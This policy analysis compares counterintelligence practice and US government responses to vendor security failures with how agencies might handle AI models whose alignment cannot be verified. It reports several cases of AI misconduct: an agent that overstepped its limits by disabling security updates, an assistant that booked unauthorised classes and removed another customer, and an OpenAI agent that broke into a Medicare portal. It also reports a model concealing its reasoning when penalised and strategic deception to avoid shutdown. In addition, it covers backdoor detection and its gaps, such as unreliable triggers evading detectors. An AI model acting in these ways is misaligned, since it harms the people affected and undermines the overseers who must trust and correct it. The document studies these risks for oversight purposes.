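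Two-person rules require two authorised people for a dangerous act, such as handling a nuclear weapon. If each officer has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being a spy, independently of the others, the chance that both members of a pair are spies is one in a million. If two copies of one model replace the officers, and the model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being misaligned, the chance that both copies are misaligned is still one in a thousand.

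The same invented figures show why a large workforce of copies is an unusual risk. Among 1,000 such officers, there is about a 63 per cent chance of at least one spy, but almost no chance of 50. With 1,000 copies of the model, there is a 0.1 per cent chance that all of them are misaligned, and otherwise none are. The expected number of spies or misaligned copies is one in both cases. Counterintelligence developed to deal with a few traitors among many loyal colleagues who might notice them. If the model were misaligned, there would be no loyal copies to notice the others.

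The allied guidance applies something like a two-person rule to agents. It recommends approval from several agents for moderate-stakes actions, and from a person as well for high-stakes ones. The human approval matters more if the agents run on the same model.

Continuous vetting of officers supplements occasional reinvestigations with automated checks of records such as arrests and debts. An agency can monitor a model much more closely, because it can log every document the model opens and every answer it gives. The agency would also have to vet each new version, because an update can change a model's behaviour in ways that a year of service rarely changes an officer's.

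After catching a spy, an agency does a damage assessment to establish what the spy betrayed. When the CIA assessed the harm done by Aldrich Ames, an officer who spied for Moscow, the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee said Ames had handed over a "veritable library" of classified estimates, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Wounded Image Shadows the CIA*. Good logs would make it easier to find out what a misaligned model had read and done. Identifying what it had left out would take much longer, because analysts would have to reread the sources. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also warn that agents' logs can be so long and repetitive that useful information is hard to find.

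### Sabotage and unintended goals

Security agencies have plenty of experience with foreign services that recruit insiders and tamper with equipment. A foreign service could also tamper with a model by poisoning its training data or planting a trigger, an input that sets off hidden behaviour. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* gives the example of a model that tells soldiers from civilians by their clothing. An enemy who tampered with its training could make it classify anyone wearing a certain military patch as a civilian.

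IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, announced a programme called TrojAI in 2019 to detect such "trojans". According to the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), test teams built collections of clean and sabotaged models, and research teams wrote software to tell them apart. The testers then ran that software on models the researchers had never seen. The programme started with image recognition and later added malware detection and language models.

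The researchers settled on two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's numerical settings without running the model. It is fast but gets much worse as models grow. Trigger inversion works backwards from a model to find an input that triggers the hidden behaviour. It needs far more computing power but was arguably more successful.

In a 2024 round with language models, the four best detectors perfectly separated clean models from sabotaged ones, whose triggers all worked more than 95 per cent of the time. The testers then tried the detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, and the worst result was about as good as random guessing. Twelve models is a small sample, but the result suggests that a saboteur might escape detection by accepting a trigger that sometimes fails.

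Removing a trojan was harder than finding one. The removal methods reduced the threat, but Reese and colleagues say defenders can't be certain a repaired model is clean. They call today's large language models an unsolved security problem, and TrojAI did not cover larger frontier models, reasoning models or agents. The researchers also ran their detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attacks. They wrote that hidden triggers were not being seen in the wild, but warned against taking comfort from this.

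TrojAI found that some models nobody had sabotaged had learned false shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, which an attacker could exploit much like planted triggers. These shortcuts caused many false alarms. They also show that the detectors can find some accidental flaws, although a mistaken association with grass is much simpler than a goal the model pursues across many tasks.

A model that acquires unintended goals in ordinary training is a less familiar problem, because no foreign service gave it instructions and some of the usual safeguards are designed for cases where someone did.

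| Safeguard | Against a trigger planted by a foreign service | Against a goal acquired in ordinary training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vetting the developer's staff | May catch the saboteur | There is no saboteur to catch |
| Tracing and signing training data | May reveal tampering | Little help if all the data is genuine |
| Searching for a trigger | Worked well on some test models | The behaviour may have no fixed trigger |
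| Limiting the model's access | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |
| Switching to another developer | Helps if the saboteur reached only one | Helps less if rivals train in similar ways |

The agencies do recognise the less familiar danger. A section on goal misalignment in their 2026 guidance describes an agent that is told to keep a system running and disables security updates to avoid restarts. The guidance also says some AI systems have shown a capacity for strategic deception, which can include hiding their abilities or misrepresenting their actions to avoid being shut down. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) applied the idea of misalignment to a news report about an AI assistant that had booked gym classes beyond the permitted dates and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had asked for neither, and no attacker was involved.

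### How well the culture has worked on people

Ames spied from inside the CIA for nearly nine years. During that time he was often drunk at work and failed to file required reports, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Who Is Minding the Spyhouse?* (1994). The Los Angeles Times' *Underlining a Monumental CIA Snafu* reports that his spying led to the deaths of at least 10 intelligence sources and compromised more than 100 operations.

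Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, spied for Moscow even longer, on and off from 1979 until his arrest in 2001. His information contributed to the executions of at least three sources. *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, found that the FBI never gave him a polygraph test or asked him to complete a financial disclosure form. The FBI reinvestigated his background once in 25 years and didn't resolve the warning signs it found.

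Hanssen broke into his colleagues' computers and then reported it as a demonstration of poor security, and nobody questioned him. Years later, specialists caught him trying to install password-breaking software on his work computer. He said he had wanted to connect a colour printer, and nothing happened to him. He also searched the FBI's case system for his own name to check whether he was under investigation. The system could record such searches, but the FBI didn't review the records unless someone had made an allegation.

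The Inspector General concluded that the FBI's security had been "based on trust" and should rely on deterrence and detection. Hanssen said he would never have spied if he had thought the risk of detection was very great. Detection can also be used on models, but it isn't clear that deterrence would work on them. A model may not respond to the threat of punishment as a person would, and penalties in training can teach it to conceal bad behaviour. OpenAI's researchers found this when they penalised a model for reasoning about cheating.

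An agency could repeat the FBI's mistake by keeping complete logs of a model's activity but never reading them. It could also explain away each odd result, especially if the model was popular and useful. According to Government Executive's *FBI valued career advancement over security, report says* (2002), a commission on the Hanssen case found that FBI agents saw internal security measures as bureaucratic and security work as a threat to their careers. Staff who think this way about checks meant to catch spies are unlikely to welcome checks that slow down a tool they like.

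The Senate's intelligence committee produced major counterintelligence legislation after the Ames case (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, *Oversight over Intelligence Activities*, 1995), and the FBI made polygraph tests a standard part of its reinvestigations after the Hanssen case. But GCN (2007) reported that the FBI's system security improvements were still incomplete six years after Hanssen's arrest.

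Too much suspicion has also done damage. James Angleton, who ran the CIA's counterintelligence from 1954 to 1974, believed a Soviet defector, Anatoliy Golitsyn, who claimed that Moscow had an agent inside the agency. The search that followed never found such an agent, but it wrecked the careers of several loyal officers, whom Congress later allowed the CIA to compensate. It also made the agency distrust real sources. The CIA confined another defector, Yuri Nosenko, for more than three years before accepting that he was genuine.

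Golitsyn warned that Moscow would send false defectors to discredit him, so anyone who contradicted him seemed to prove him right. An official could make the same mistake with AI by treating every test a model passes as proof that it is deceptive. But a sound model is at least as likely to pass as a deceptive one, so a pass is at worst uninformative and can't count as evidence of deception.

The FBI made a related mistake while looking for Hanssen. It spent years investigating an innocent CIA officer, partly because investigators believed an objective and scientific process had identified him. Senior managers had serious doubts but didn't insist on looking elsewhere. A trojan detector with a good record on test models could inspire similar misplaced confidence, whether it clears a model or flags one.

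### Tighter access or withdrawal

American clearance rules resolve doubts about a person in favour of national security, usually by refusing access. If agencies applied that standard literally to AI models, they would exclude all of them from classified work, because the models' alignment is unverified. In practice, agencies deny or revoke people's clearances over specific doubts, such as unexplained money or lies on a form, rather than merely because loyalty is impossible to prove.

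The measures published so far restrict AI models but do not exclude them. The allied guidance says organisations should use AI agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. It recommends introducing them gradually, giving them more autonomy as evidence accumulates, and keeping the ability to return to an earlier version. Reese and colleagues recommend independent testing before deployment in critical systems, several layers of defence, and monitoring afterwards. The Pentagon requires developers to treat AI-generated code as unverified. None of these measures bars a particular model because of doubts about its goals.

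The guidance is also only advice, and the NSA, which helped write it, may not be following it closely. A month later, the NSA was reported to be using Mythos for cyber attacks, which are not low-risk or non-sensitive work. The NSA might answer that its specialists can control an agent better than most organisations can. Officials who wanted to keep agents away from sensitive work also had to contend with NSPM-11, President Trump's June instruction to adopt the most advanced models without delay.

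An agency would have a stronger counterintelligence case for withdrawing a model if it found specific evidence against it. Even with such evidence against a person, agencies don't always remove the suspect first. When the FBI identified Hanssen as a spy in late 2000, it offered him a senior job at headquarters, where it could watch him more closely, and arrested him in February 2001. Investigators often need to leave a suspect in place to gather evidence. With a model, they could take the live version out of service and study a copy on an isolated network, if the agency had another way to do the work.

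## Do governments drop software vendors after major security failures?

The US government has usually kept buying from American software companies after serious security failures, even when official reviewers blamed the company. It has sometimes told agencies to disconnect a product within days, but has then let them reconnect it after a repair. Microsoft, SolarWinds and Ivanti have all had such a failure since 2020. The government has treated foreign companies such as Kaspersky and Huawei more harshly. In all three American cases, hackers had demonstrably broken in, so officials had stronger reasons to drop the vendor than they have with an AI model whose alignment is merely unverified.

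### Microsoft

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government read the email of senior American officials, including Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the ambassador to Beijing, Nicholas Burns. They downloaded about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and private-sector experts that investigated major cyber incidents, reported these details in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

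The hackers had stolen a key that Microsoft used to sign the digital passes that let people into their accounts. Anyone who holds such a key can create valid passes. Microsoft had issued this key in 2016 for consumer accounts only, but because of a flaw in its systems, passes signed with it also worked for business and government accounts. The hackers could therefore open almost any mailbox on Microsoft's Exchange Online service, anywhere in the world.

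Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021. It used to replace such keys by hand, but it stopped that year after a large cloud outage and never finished an automatic system. The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion, through an alert its staff had built on a log of who opened which mailbox. Microsoft supplied that log only to customers with a premium licence.

The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture "was inadequate and requires an overhaul". It also found that Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key, though the company had drawn up 46 hypotheses. In September 2023 Microsoft published a post giving a probable explanation. It later found that it had no evidence for a central part of that explanation, but did not correct the post until March 2024.

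The theft worried the board far more because Microsoft couldn't explain it, and so couldn't tell whether it had closed the security gap. Customers who believed the published explanation couldn't judge their own risk either. Still, the board didn't advise agencies to leave Microsoft. It asked the company's leaders to publish a plan for security reforms with deadlines, and to consider holding back new features in the meantime. It also asked the government to create a process for special reviews of approved cloud services after especially serious incidents.

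In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed another breach, in which hackers whom the US government ties to Russian intelligence had entered its corporate email. It later found that they had also reached some of its source code. In July 2025 attackers exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, on servers that customers ran themselves. Federal agencies were among the victims.

The same month, journalists revealed that Microsoft had been using engineers in China to help maintain Pentagon cloud systems. American "digital escorts" with security clearances supervised the engineers, but often lacked the technical skill to tell whether their work was safe. Microsoft said it had stopped using China-based engineers on these systems.

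Microsoft remained a Pentagon supplier through all of this. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced a five-year agreement for Microsoft products, held by the reseller Dell. The Department of War's *Modernizing the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) values the agreement at about $9.7 billion, or roughly $1.9 billion a year. It covers office software, cloud subscriptions and licences for classified networks. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, who had ordered commanders to remove Claude less than three months earlier, called it "a foundational investment in decision advantage".

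### SolarWinds

SolarWinds, a Texas company, makes Orion, a program that agencies use to monitor and manage their networks. In 2020 Russian hackers hid malicious code in Orion's official updates, which customers then installed. SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers could have received a bad update, but the hackers broke into far fewer. They compromised nine federal agencies, according to a GAO report summarised in Industrial Cyber's *GAO scrutinizes federal responses to SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange cybersecurity incidents*. The victims listed in CSIS's *Lessons Learned from a Cyberattack* include the Treasury, parts of the Pentagon, and the Energy Department, whose nuclear security agency manages the weapons stockpile.

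The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which oversees the security of civilian federal networks, issued *Emergency Directive 21-01* in December 2020, within days of the discovery. CISA told agencies to disconnect Orion or power it down, calling this "the only known mitigation measure currently available". Agencies could not reconnect the affected machines until CISA allowed it.

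Agencies could soon use the software again. On 6 January 2021, CISA (2021) said they could run an updated version if they had no evidence that the intruders had gone further into their networks and if they accepted the risk. The NSA had examined the updated version and verified that the known malicious code was gone.

Most of SolarWinds' customers stayed after it was hacked. In the first three months of 2021, 87 per cent of customers with maintenance contracts due for renewal renewed them, compared with a usual rate of more than 90 per cent, according to CRN's *SolarWinds Notches 87 Percent Customer Renewal Rate Despite Hack*. The company's finance chief said federal customers took a little more work but were renewing too. Roll Call's *SolarWinds says its new security measures are reassuring clients* (2022) reported that the company had spent $25 million on improving its security.

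Procurement records show that the government was still buying SolarWinds products years after the attack. In July 2023 the Pentagon issued a purchasing agreement for them that runs until September 2032 and is also open to the intelligence agencies, according to DoD ESI's *SolarWinds ESI Ordering Guide* (2025). Starbridge, a commercial database of public contracts, lists a renewal of SolarWinds licences in July 2024 by the Treasury, one of the departments hacked more than three years earlier. It also lists another office's renewal of Orion itself in June 2025. SamSearch's *SOLARWINDS* (2026) records that an Air Force base in South Carolina asked for bids to supply SolarWinds software by brand name in May 2026.

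These records don't show the government's total spending on SolarWinds, which could have fallen after the breach. A purchasing agreement sets terms for orders but doesn't require anyone to place them. Still, the Pentagon would have had little reason to negotiate terms covering nine years with a supplier it planned to drop.

### Ivanti

Ivanti's Connect Secure lets employees reach an agency's internal network from outside, and Policy Secure controls which devices may join that network. An intruder who takes over either product is well placed to steal passwords and move deeper into the network. In January 2024 hackers were exploiting flaws in both, and some had got around Ivanti's first countermeasures.

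CISA's *Supplemental Direction V1*, issued on Wednesday 31 January, gave civilian agencies until the end of Friday to disconnect every copy of the software. Under the same order, an agency could reconnect a device after resetting it to factory settings, rebuilding it with a corrected version of the software, and replacing the passwords, keys and certificates it had held. The agency also had to assume that hackers had compromised the user accounts connected to the device.

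Nine days later, CISA issued a much more serious assessment in *Supplemental Direction V2*, which told agencies to assume that a skilled intruder could keep access after the factory reset and lie dormant for any length of time. Ivanti's integrity checker, a tool for detecting tampering, was of limited use because some intruders had minimised the traces they left. CISA warned that continuing to run the devices carried "significant risk", but still let agencies reconnect them if they followed the same steps and installed future security updates within 48 hours.

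Officials told reporters that about 15 agencies had been using the Ivanti products (Greig, *All federal civilian agencies ordered to disconnect at-risk Ivanti products by Friday*). CISA was one of the victims, The Record reported. The number of agencies that later reconnected is unknown. Agencies had to report the status of their devices to CISA, which was due to send a summary to four senior officials by June 2024, but CISA does not appear to have published a count.

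The second order sets a deadline for agencies that had already reconnected, and excuses agencies that had not reconnected and did not intend to from further action. Later that month, in *Threat Actors Exploit Multiple Vulnerabilities in Ivanti Connect Secure*, CISA and its partner agencies urged all organisations to consider the risk when deciding whether to keep running the devices. Some agencies may therefore have stopped using the devices for good, but they could decide that for themselves.

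### Why agencies keep a vendor that has failed

| Company | Main federal response | Position a year or more later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | Calls for reform; no order to disconnect its cloud email | $9.7 billion Pentagon agreement in 2026 |
| SolarWinds | Disconnect at once; reconnection possible after about three weeks | Pentagon purchasing agreement to 2032; Treasury renewal in 2024 |
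| Ivanti | Disconnect within about two days; reconnection possible after a rebuild | No public count of agencies that reconnected |

The government was strictest about the products that were easiest to replace. Several companies sell remote-access gateways like Ivanti's, and only about 15 agencies had to act. Orion, which FedScoop described as operating at the heart of some crucial federal systems, was harder to do without. An order to disconnect Microsoft's email would have left much of the government unable to work.

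The difference also has a technical reason. Microsoft could cancel the stolen key and repair its own cloud for every customer at once, whereas each agency had to secure its own copies of Orion and the Ivanti products. This explains why nobody ordered an emergency disconnection, but not why the government signed a larger commitment with Microsoft when it could have moved to other suppliers over several years.

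Bundled licences make such a move more expensive. The Pentagon's 2026 agreement puts email, documents, cloud services and collaboration tools under one contract, so replacing one of them may save little while the department still pays for the rest. Security features can also be part of the bundle. After the SolarWinds attack, in which hackers also exploited weaknesses in Microsoft products, Senator Ron Wyden asked the government to "reevaluate its dependence on Microsoft" before giving the company more contracts. Microsoft then offered agencies $150 million in technical services to improve their security. ProPublica reported that this made agencies more dependent on Microsoft's products, because leaving after a free upgrade would have been costly and disruptive.

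A security failure can lead customers to spend more with the company that failed. The State Department caught the 2023 theft only because it had paid for Microsoft's premium logging. That gave other agencies a reason to buy the same licence. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that cloud companies provide basic logs at no extra charge.

Purchasing rules also favour suppliers that already have an agreement. Under the Pentagon's regulations, a buyer who needs software covered by a department-wide agreement must normally order it through that agreement or ask for a waiver. An office can still buy a different product, but the SolarWinds agreement makes it easy to stay with SolarWinds. Security may have had little influence on the original purchase. In Politico's *How US agencies’ trust in untested software opened the door to hackers*, Bryan Ware, a former CISA official, said it was "not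 a significant consideration or even well understood". The government had no central inventory of its software, just as it had no list of its BlackBerry users in 2005.

In all three cases officials could also blame a hostile foreign state. This was partly an excuse, but it was also accurate. Even a careful company may fail to keep out a determined intelligence service, and a replacement vendor would have faced the same attackers. CSIS cites a Wall Street Journal report that about 30 per cent of the victims in the campaign associated with SolarWinds had no connection to its products, so dropping SolarWinds would not have protected them.

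Finally, officials could set a task and declare it finished. In January 2026 CISA closed ten old emergency orders, including the SolarWinds order and one from 2024 about the Russian intrusion into Microsoft. HSToday's *CISA Retires Ten Emergency Directives* reports that CISA considered both to have achieved their objectives. The Ivanti order is missing from the list in TechRadar's *10 emergency directives retired as CISA declares them redundant*, which suggests it was still open, although CISA could have closed it separately.

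### A repair that nobody can confirm

Checking a repair is much harder with an AI model. The NSA could verify the new version of Orion because it knew which malicious code to look for. If an agency doubts a model's alignment, it has no equivalent code to find and delete. The developer can retrain the model, but a hidden behaviour may survive, as it did in the *Sleeper Agents* experiments.

Agencies kept SolarWinds partly because they could repair Orion. They might be more likely to drop an AI model that they couldn't repair. An official who strictly applied CISA's reasoning of December 2020 would keep a suspect model switched off until someone found another way to reduce the risk.

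CISA could tell agencies to disconnect SolarWinds Orion because they could expect to have it or a similar product running again soon. Withdrawing an AI model over unverified alignment would be much more disruptive because officials couldn't promise that the model or a substitute would be available soon. Few would choose to do it while the model seems to be working well.

In two cases, which is only limited evidence, the government also stayed with a vendor when it could not confirm that the problem was fixed. Ivanti's integrity checker could miss an intruder who hid well, much as a test can miss a model that recognises that it is being tested. CISA warned that the intruder might wait indefinitely, but agencies were still allowed to reconnect Ivanti's products. Microsoft could not explain how its key was stolen, and the Pentagon went on to buy more from it. Agencies are probably less likely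 to drop a vendor over unverified alignment than over an ordinary software flaw, because the disruption would have no clear end and there would be no confirmed attack to justify it.

The comparison has limits. CISA's emergency orders don't apply to national security systems or to anything the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies operate, so those bodies would have to order any disconnection themselves. Davies's memo on Claude shows that the Pentagon can do this. A clean security record doesn't protect a supplier either, since Anthropic lost its Pentagon work without a breach, while Microsoft kept its contracts after several. The Pentagon could turn to rival models when it removed Claude, but it has no comparable replacement for Microsoft's whole range of products.

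If a misaligned model sabotaged an agency's work, its developer might also find it harder to share the blame, because there would be no Russian or Chinese hacker to accuse. The agency might switch the model off as quickly as civilian agencies had to disconnect Orion. Within weeks the developer would probably offer a retrained version that passed every test, and an official would have to decide whether to accept the risk without the kind of assurance the NSA gave for SolarWinds.

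## Why are foreign vendors excluded more readily than domestic ones?

Governments exclude foreign suppliers more readily mainly because a rival state could order its own companies to spy or cause damage. The US government has not waited for proof that a company had done so. In each of these cases it acted on the possibility of harm:

| Product | Main US measures | Grounds for acting |
| --- | --- | --- |
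| Kaspersky antivirus software | Removal order, 2017; statutory ban, from 2018; sales ban, 2024 | Russia could use the software against American computers |
| Huawei and ZTE network equipment | Federal procurement ban, from 2019; paid replacement in small carriers' networks | China could use the equipment to spy or disrupt |
| DJI and other foreign-made drones | Pentagon blacklisting of DJI, 2022; no approval for new foreign models, from December 2025 | DJI's alleged ties to China's military; for the approval ban, manufacture abroad |
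| DeepSeek AI models | Bans on government devices and Pentagon systems, from 2025 | Chinese origin and control of data |
| TikTok | Ban on federal devices, 2022; law requiring a sale, 2024 | China could obtain users' data or influence what they see |

### Kaspersky

Kaspersky Lab is an antivirus company based in Moscow. Antivirus software needs access to almost everything on a computer, so whoever controls it can read files or install malicious code. The Moscow Times (2017) reported that in September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security gave agencies a month to find their Kaspersky products and three months to begin removing them. According to the Department of Homeland Security's notice (2017), the law behind the order covers any "known or reasonably suspected" threat.

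Congress then banned Kaspersky's software throughout the federal government, starting in October 2018. Kaspersky sued, arguing that Congress had punished it without a trial. The company said in its complaint that Homeland Security officials had testified that they had no conclusive evidence it had ever helped anyone breach a government system.

Kaspersky lost its challenge to Congress's ban on government use of its software. In *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2018), Judge David Tatel wrote for the D.C. Circuit that Congress didn't have to wait to find out whether the software would cause harm, because a "not insignificant probability" of very serious harm was enough. Experts had told Congress that Russia could exploit the software even without the company's cooperation. Courthouse News Service quotes Tatel's description of the ban as "no more than a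 customer's decision to take its business elsewhere".

In 2024 the Commerce Department also barred Kaspersky from selling to private American customers. New sales had to end on 20 July and updates on 29 September. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024) states that the risk depended on whether Russia could use the software, not on how well it caught viruses. Kaspersky did not dispute that it had to comply with requests from Russia's security service.

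Kaspersky offered to change its American staffing and add technical safeguards. The US Commerce Department rejected the offer because staff in Russia would still have access and engineers could hide weaknesses in the code. It also worried that Kaspersky might withhold virus updates from particular customers, who would find this hard to notice.

### Huawei and ZTE

Section 889 of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2019 barred agencies from buying telecoms equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A year later, it also barred them from contracting with companies that used the equipment in important parts of their systems. Congress named Huawei and ZTE in the law, so agencies don't have to prove sabotage before refusing the equipment. Huawei challenged the law, but in February 2020 a federal judge in Texas dismissed the case, relying partly on the Kaspersky ruling.

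Removing equipment that was already in use took much longer. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) put both companies on its list of unacceptable security risks in March 2021, and Congress provided $1.9 billion to help small carriers replace the equipment. The FCC approved costs of about $4.98 billion, so it could at first refund only about 40 per cent of them. Many of the carriers were rural companies that couldn't cover the rest, and they asked for more time. Congress authorised the missing $3.08 billion in December 2024, four years after the original appropriation.

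### Drones

DJI, a Chinese company and the world's largest drone maker, is fighting the U.S. government over two lists. The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies bars the department from contracting with DJI, and from 2027 it will also bar purchases of DJI products through third parties. On 14 August 2026, the D.C. Circuit ordered a lower court to reconsider DJI's listing (Godoy and Freifeld, 2026, *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon’s blacklist*).

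The court found "no publicly stated rationale" for the claim that DJI contributes to China's defence industry, but it said the lower court could look for one in the classified record. Earlier that month, another judge had temporarily barred the Pentagon from listing WuXi AppTec, a Chinese biotechnology company, for lack of evidence. Judges therefore require some evidence of a company's ties to China's military system, but the Pentagon doesn't have to show that a drone has ever been used to spy on anyone.

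The FCC's measure is broader. In December 2025 it stopped approving new models of any drone made abroad, citing a White House-led finding that such drones "could enable persistent surveillance". The finding treats every foreign-made drone as an unacceptable risk unless the Pentagon or Homeland Security clears it, according to the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2025). The law firm Pillsbury notes that the finding didn't mention DJI.

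DJI sued the FCC in February 2026, complaining that the agency had banned a whole category of products without making findings about individual products. The FCC replied that the law gave it no choice (Broadband Breakfast, *Chinese Drone Company Sues FCC Over Blacklisting*, 2026).

A similar rule for AI would keep every model out of security work until someone showed it was safe. But the drone rule is less restrictive than it sounds. Tom's Hardware's *DJI sues the FCC over its prohibition on importing new foreign-made drones* reports that DJI can still sell its existing models, and Mondaq reports that the FCC has since issued exemptions and clarifications.

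### DeepSeek

In January 2025, the US Navy told its staff not to use DeepSeek, days after the company released its R1 model. Other agencies followed, and Congress later barred the Pentagon from using DeepSeek's AI. Officials worried mostly about data, because the public app sends what users type to servers in China.

Agencies began banning DeepSeek's models months before the US government published detailed evidence of a flaw in them, in September 2025. The government's AI standards centre found that AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks as agents built on American frontier models.

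DeepSeek also lets anyone download its models. A copy on an agency's own isolated network would send nothing to China, so the remaining worry would be what the developer had trained into it. Congress defined the Pentagon's ban by developer, so it appears to cover such copies. This is probably the closest any government has come to excluding a model because of what might be hidden inside it. But Congress chose DeepSeek because it is Chinese, and American models, which are just as hard to inspect, remained in use.

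### Why foreign companies fare worse

In most cases, agencies exclude foreign vendors because foreign governments have power over their companies. Russian law requires Kaspersky to help the security services, and a 2017 Chinese law requires organisations to support state intelligence work. An American company may also have to obey its government, but an American agency has much less reason to fear that.

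This explanation doesn't account for the FCC's drone rule, which applies to drones from friendly countries as well as China. Trade and industrial policy explain the rule better. According to the White House finding, drones "must be produced in the United States" partly so that American factories can meet wartime demand.

Trade aims explain much less about Huawei's exclusion. Congress spent billions of dollars on replacing its equipment, and much of that business went to Ericsson of Sweden and Nokia of Finland because no large American company made the main radio equipment for mobile networks.

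The Huawei case also weakens the theory that governments exclude foreign products because they are easy to replace, since the government went ahead with replacing Huawei equipment even though it was expensive. Still, the largest American carriers had mostly avoided Huawei, so the disruption fell on small companies with limited political influence. Replacing Microsoft, which kept its government work after serious security failures, would disrupt the agencies themselves. Cost also affected how fast and how far the government went. Congress left the replacement programme short of money for four years, and the FCC allowed people to keep flying the drones they already had.

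Courts, lobbyists and voters are thought to protect domestic companies better, but foreign companies can also sue in American courts. Kaspersky sued through a Massachusetts corporation as well as its British parent, and courts also heard Huawei and DJI. These companies have mostly lost because judges defer to the government on security risks from rival states. Anthropic had a stronger argument in California, where the judge found that officials had retaliated against it for its speech.

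TikTok shows how much voters can matter. In 2024 Congress required its Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app's American business by 19 January 2025 or lose access to American app stores. The government admitted it had no specific intelligence that China had made TikTok manipulate what Americans saw. The Supreme Court upheld the law two days before the deadline, accepting that China could use the app to collect data on Americans.

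Foreign ownership did not make TikTok easy to ban, because about 170 million Americans used it. President Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement of the ban, and in January 2026 a deal moved the American business into a joint venture in which ByteDance kept just under 20 per cent.

A government can stop using a product much more easily than it can take it away from the public, as the US found with TikTok. Congress ordered the app's removal from agencies' devices in December 2022, and the White House gave agencies 30 days to do it. But a frontier model used in security work is in some ways harder to give up, because the government would lose something it needs.

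Governments may also protect domestic developers as national assets. But the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk even though it valued the company's model. It treated Anthropic similarly to foreign suppliers because it feared that someone outside the government could decide how the product would behave during an operation. Nationality matters because it usually indicates who has that control, but a domestic supplier can raise the same fear by insisting on limits.

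### How much evidence is enough

To exclude a supplier, the government in practice needs evidence that the supplier is under suspect control and that its product could do serious harm, but not that the supplier has done anything wrong. For the drone rule, the government relied on foreign manufacture instead of evidence about the supplier.

Tatel's reasoning seems to apply to AI as well. A model with unverified alignment may have a "not insignificant" chance of being misaligned, and one used for intelligence or targeting could do great damage. The cases differ in what a government gains by switching suppliers. If the current supplier has a chance *p* of causing harm worth *H*, the replacement has a chance *q*, and switching costs *C*, the expected benefit of switching is (*p* − *q*) × *H* − *C*.

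Suppose, using invented figures, that the harm would cost $10 billion and switching products would cost $50 million. Replacing an antivirus company that has a 2 per cent chance of causing the harm with one that has a 0.5 per cent chance would reduce the expected harm by $150 million, for a net benefit of $100 million. If two AI models each have a 2 per cent chance of serious misalignment, switching between them would cost $50 million without reducing the expected harm. Giving up AI altogether would avoid $200 million of expected harm, but would be worthwhile only if working without any model cost less than that.

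This also explains why the courts let Congress single out Kaspersky. Experts had warned about that company in particular, and Judge Tatel called it "in a class of its own". Unverified alignment doesn't set any frontier model apart from the others in this way.

Britain's treatment of Huawei is a better test of how a government responds when it can't verify a product. From 2010 Huawei paid for a centre in Oxfordshire where British specialists, under government supervision, examined its equipment and source code. In 2019 the centre's oversight board reported that it could give only limited assurance that Britain could manage the long-term risks. The specialists had found serious engineering faults, which British officials did not attribute to Chinese interference. The specialists also couldn't confirm that the code they had inspected matched the code running in British networks.

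In January 2020 Britain stopped short of banning Huawei, but kept it out of the most sensitive parts of its 5G mobile networks and capped its share of the rest at 35 per cent. It ordered all Huawei equipment removed from those networks only in July, after American sanctions cut the company off from the chips it had been using. British officials expected the replacement chips to be even harder to check. The government accepted up to £2 billion in extra costs and a delay of two to three years to the 5G rollout.

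The change of chips made verification harder, so doubts about the product contributed to the ban. But Britain already considered Huawei a high-risk vendor because of its ties to China. None of these cases shows a government excluding a trusted supplier's product solely because nobody could verify that it was safe.

### Allies as foreign customers

British, Australian and Japanese agencies have some of the same reasons to worry about American AI suppliers that American agencies have to worry about Chinese ones. American law can require companies to hand over data they store abroad. The US government can also cut off foreign users' access to a model, as its June 2026 export order on Claude Fable 5 showed.

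Some governments have restricted American chatbots, usually to protect data. Italy's privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT for about a month in 2023. In January 2025 the finance ministry of India, an American partner but not a treaty ally, told staff not to use AI tools such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek on office devices because of the risk to confidential documents. No allied government appears to have announced that it was withdrawing a leading American model from security work because it distrusted the model or its developer.

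Australia has treated Chinese and American AI differently. In February 2025 it banned DeepSeek from all government systems and devices, citing an unacceptable security risk, without alleging that DeepSeek had attacked anything. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI discovered the breach in August but didn't tell the government until 10 September.

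Australia announced an investigation and a review but apparently did not ban OpenAI's models. It also decided to retire its vulnerable systems faster (The Queenslander, *AI breach prompts leaders to hit refresh on old tech*, 2026). Prime Minister Albanese called the breach unacceptable and backed international controls on frontier models, while his government continued to seek cooperation with American developers. "We can't ignore AI or prevent it," he told the United Nations, as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026).

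An OpenAI agent that had acted against its developer's intentions inside a government system drew a milder response than DeepSeek's model, which came from a distrusted country but had not been accused of such behavior. Differences between the two cases partly justify this. The OpenAI agent reached aggregate statistics and file names rather than patient records, and OpenAI was running it for its own research. DeepSeek's app could have sent officials' queries to China every day.

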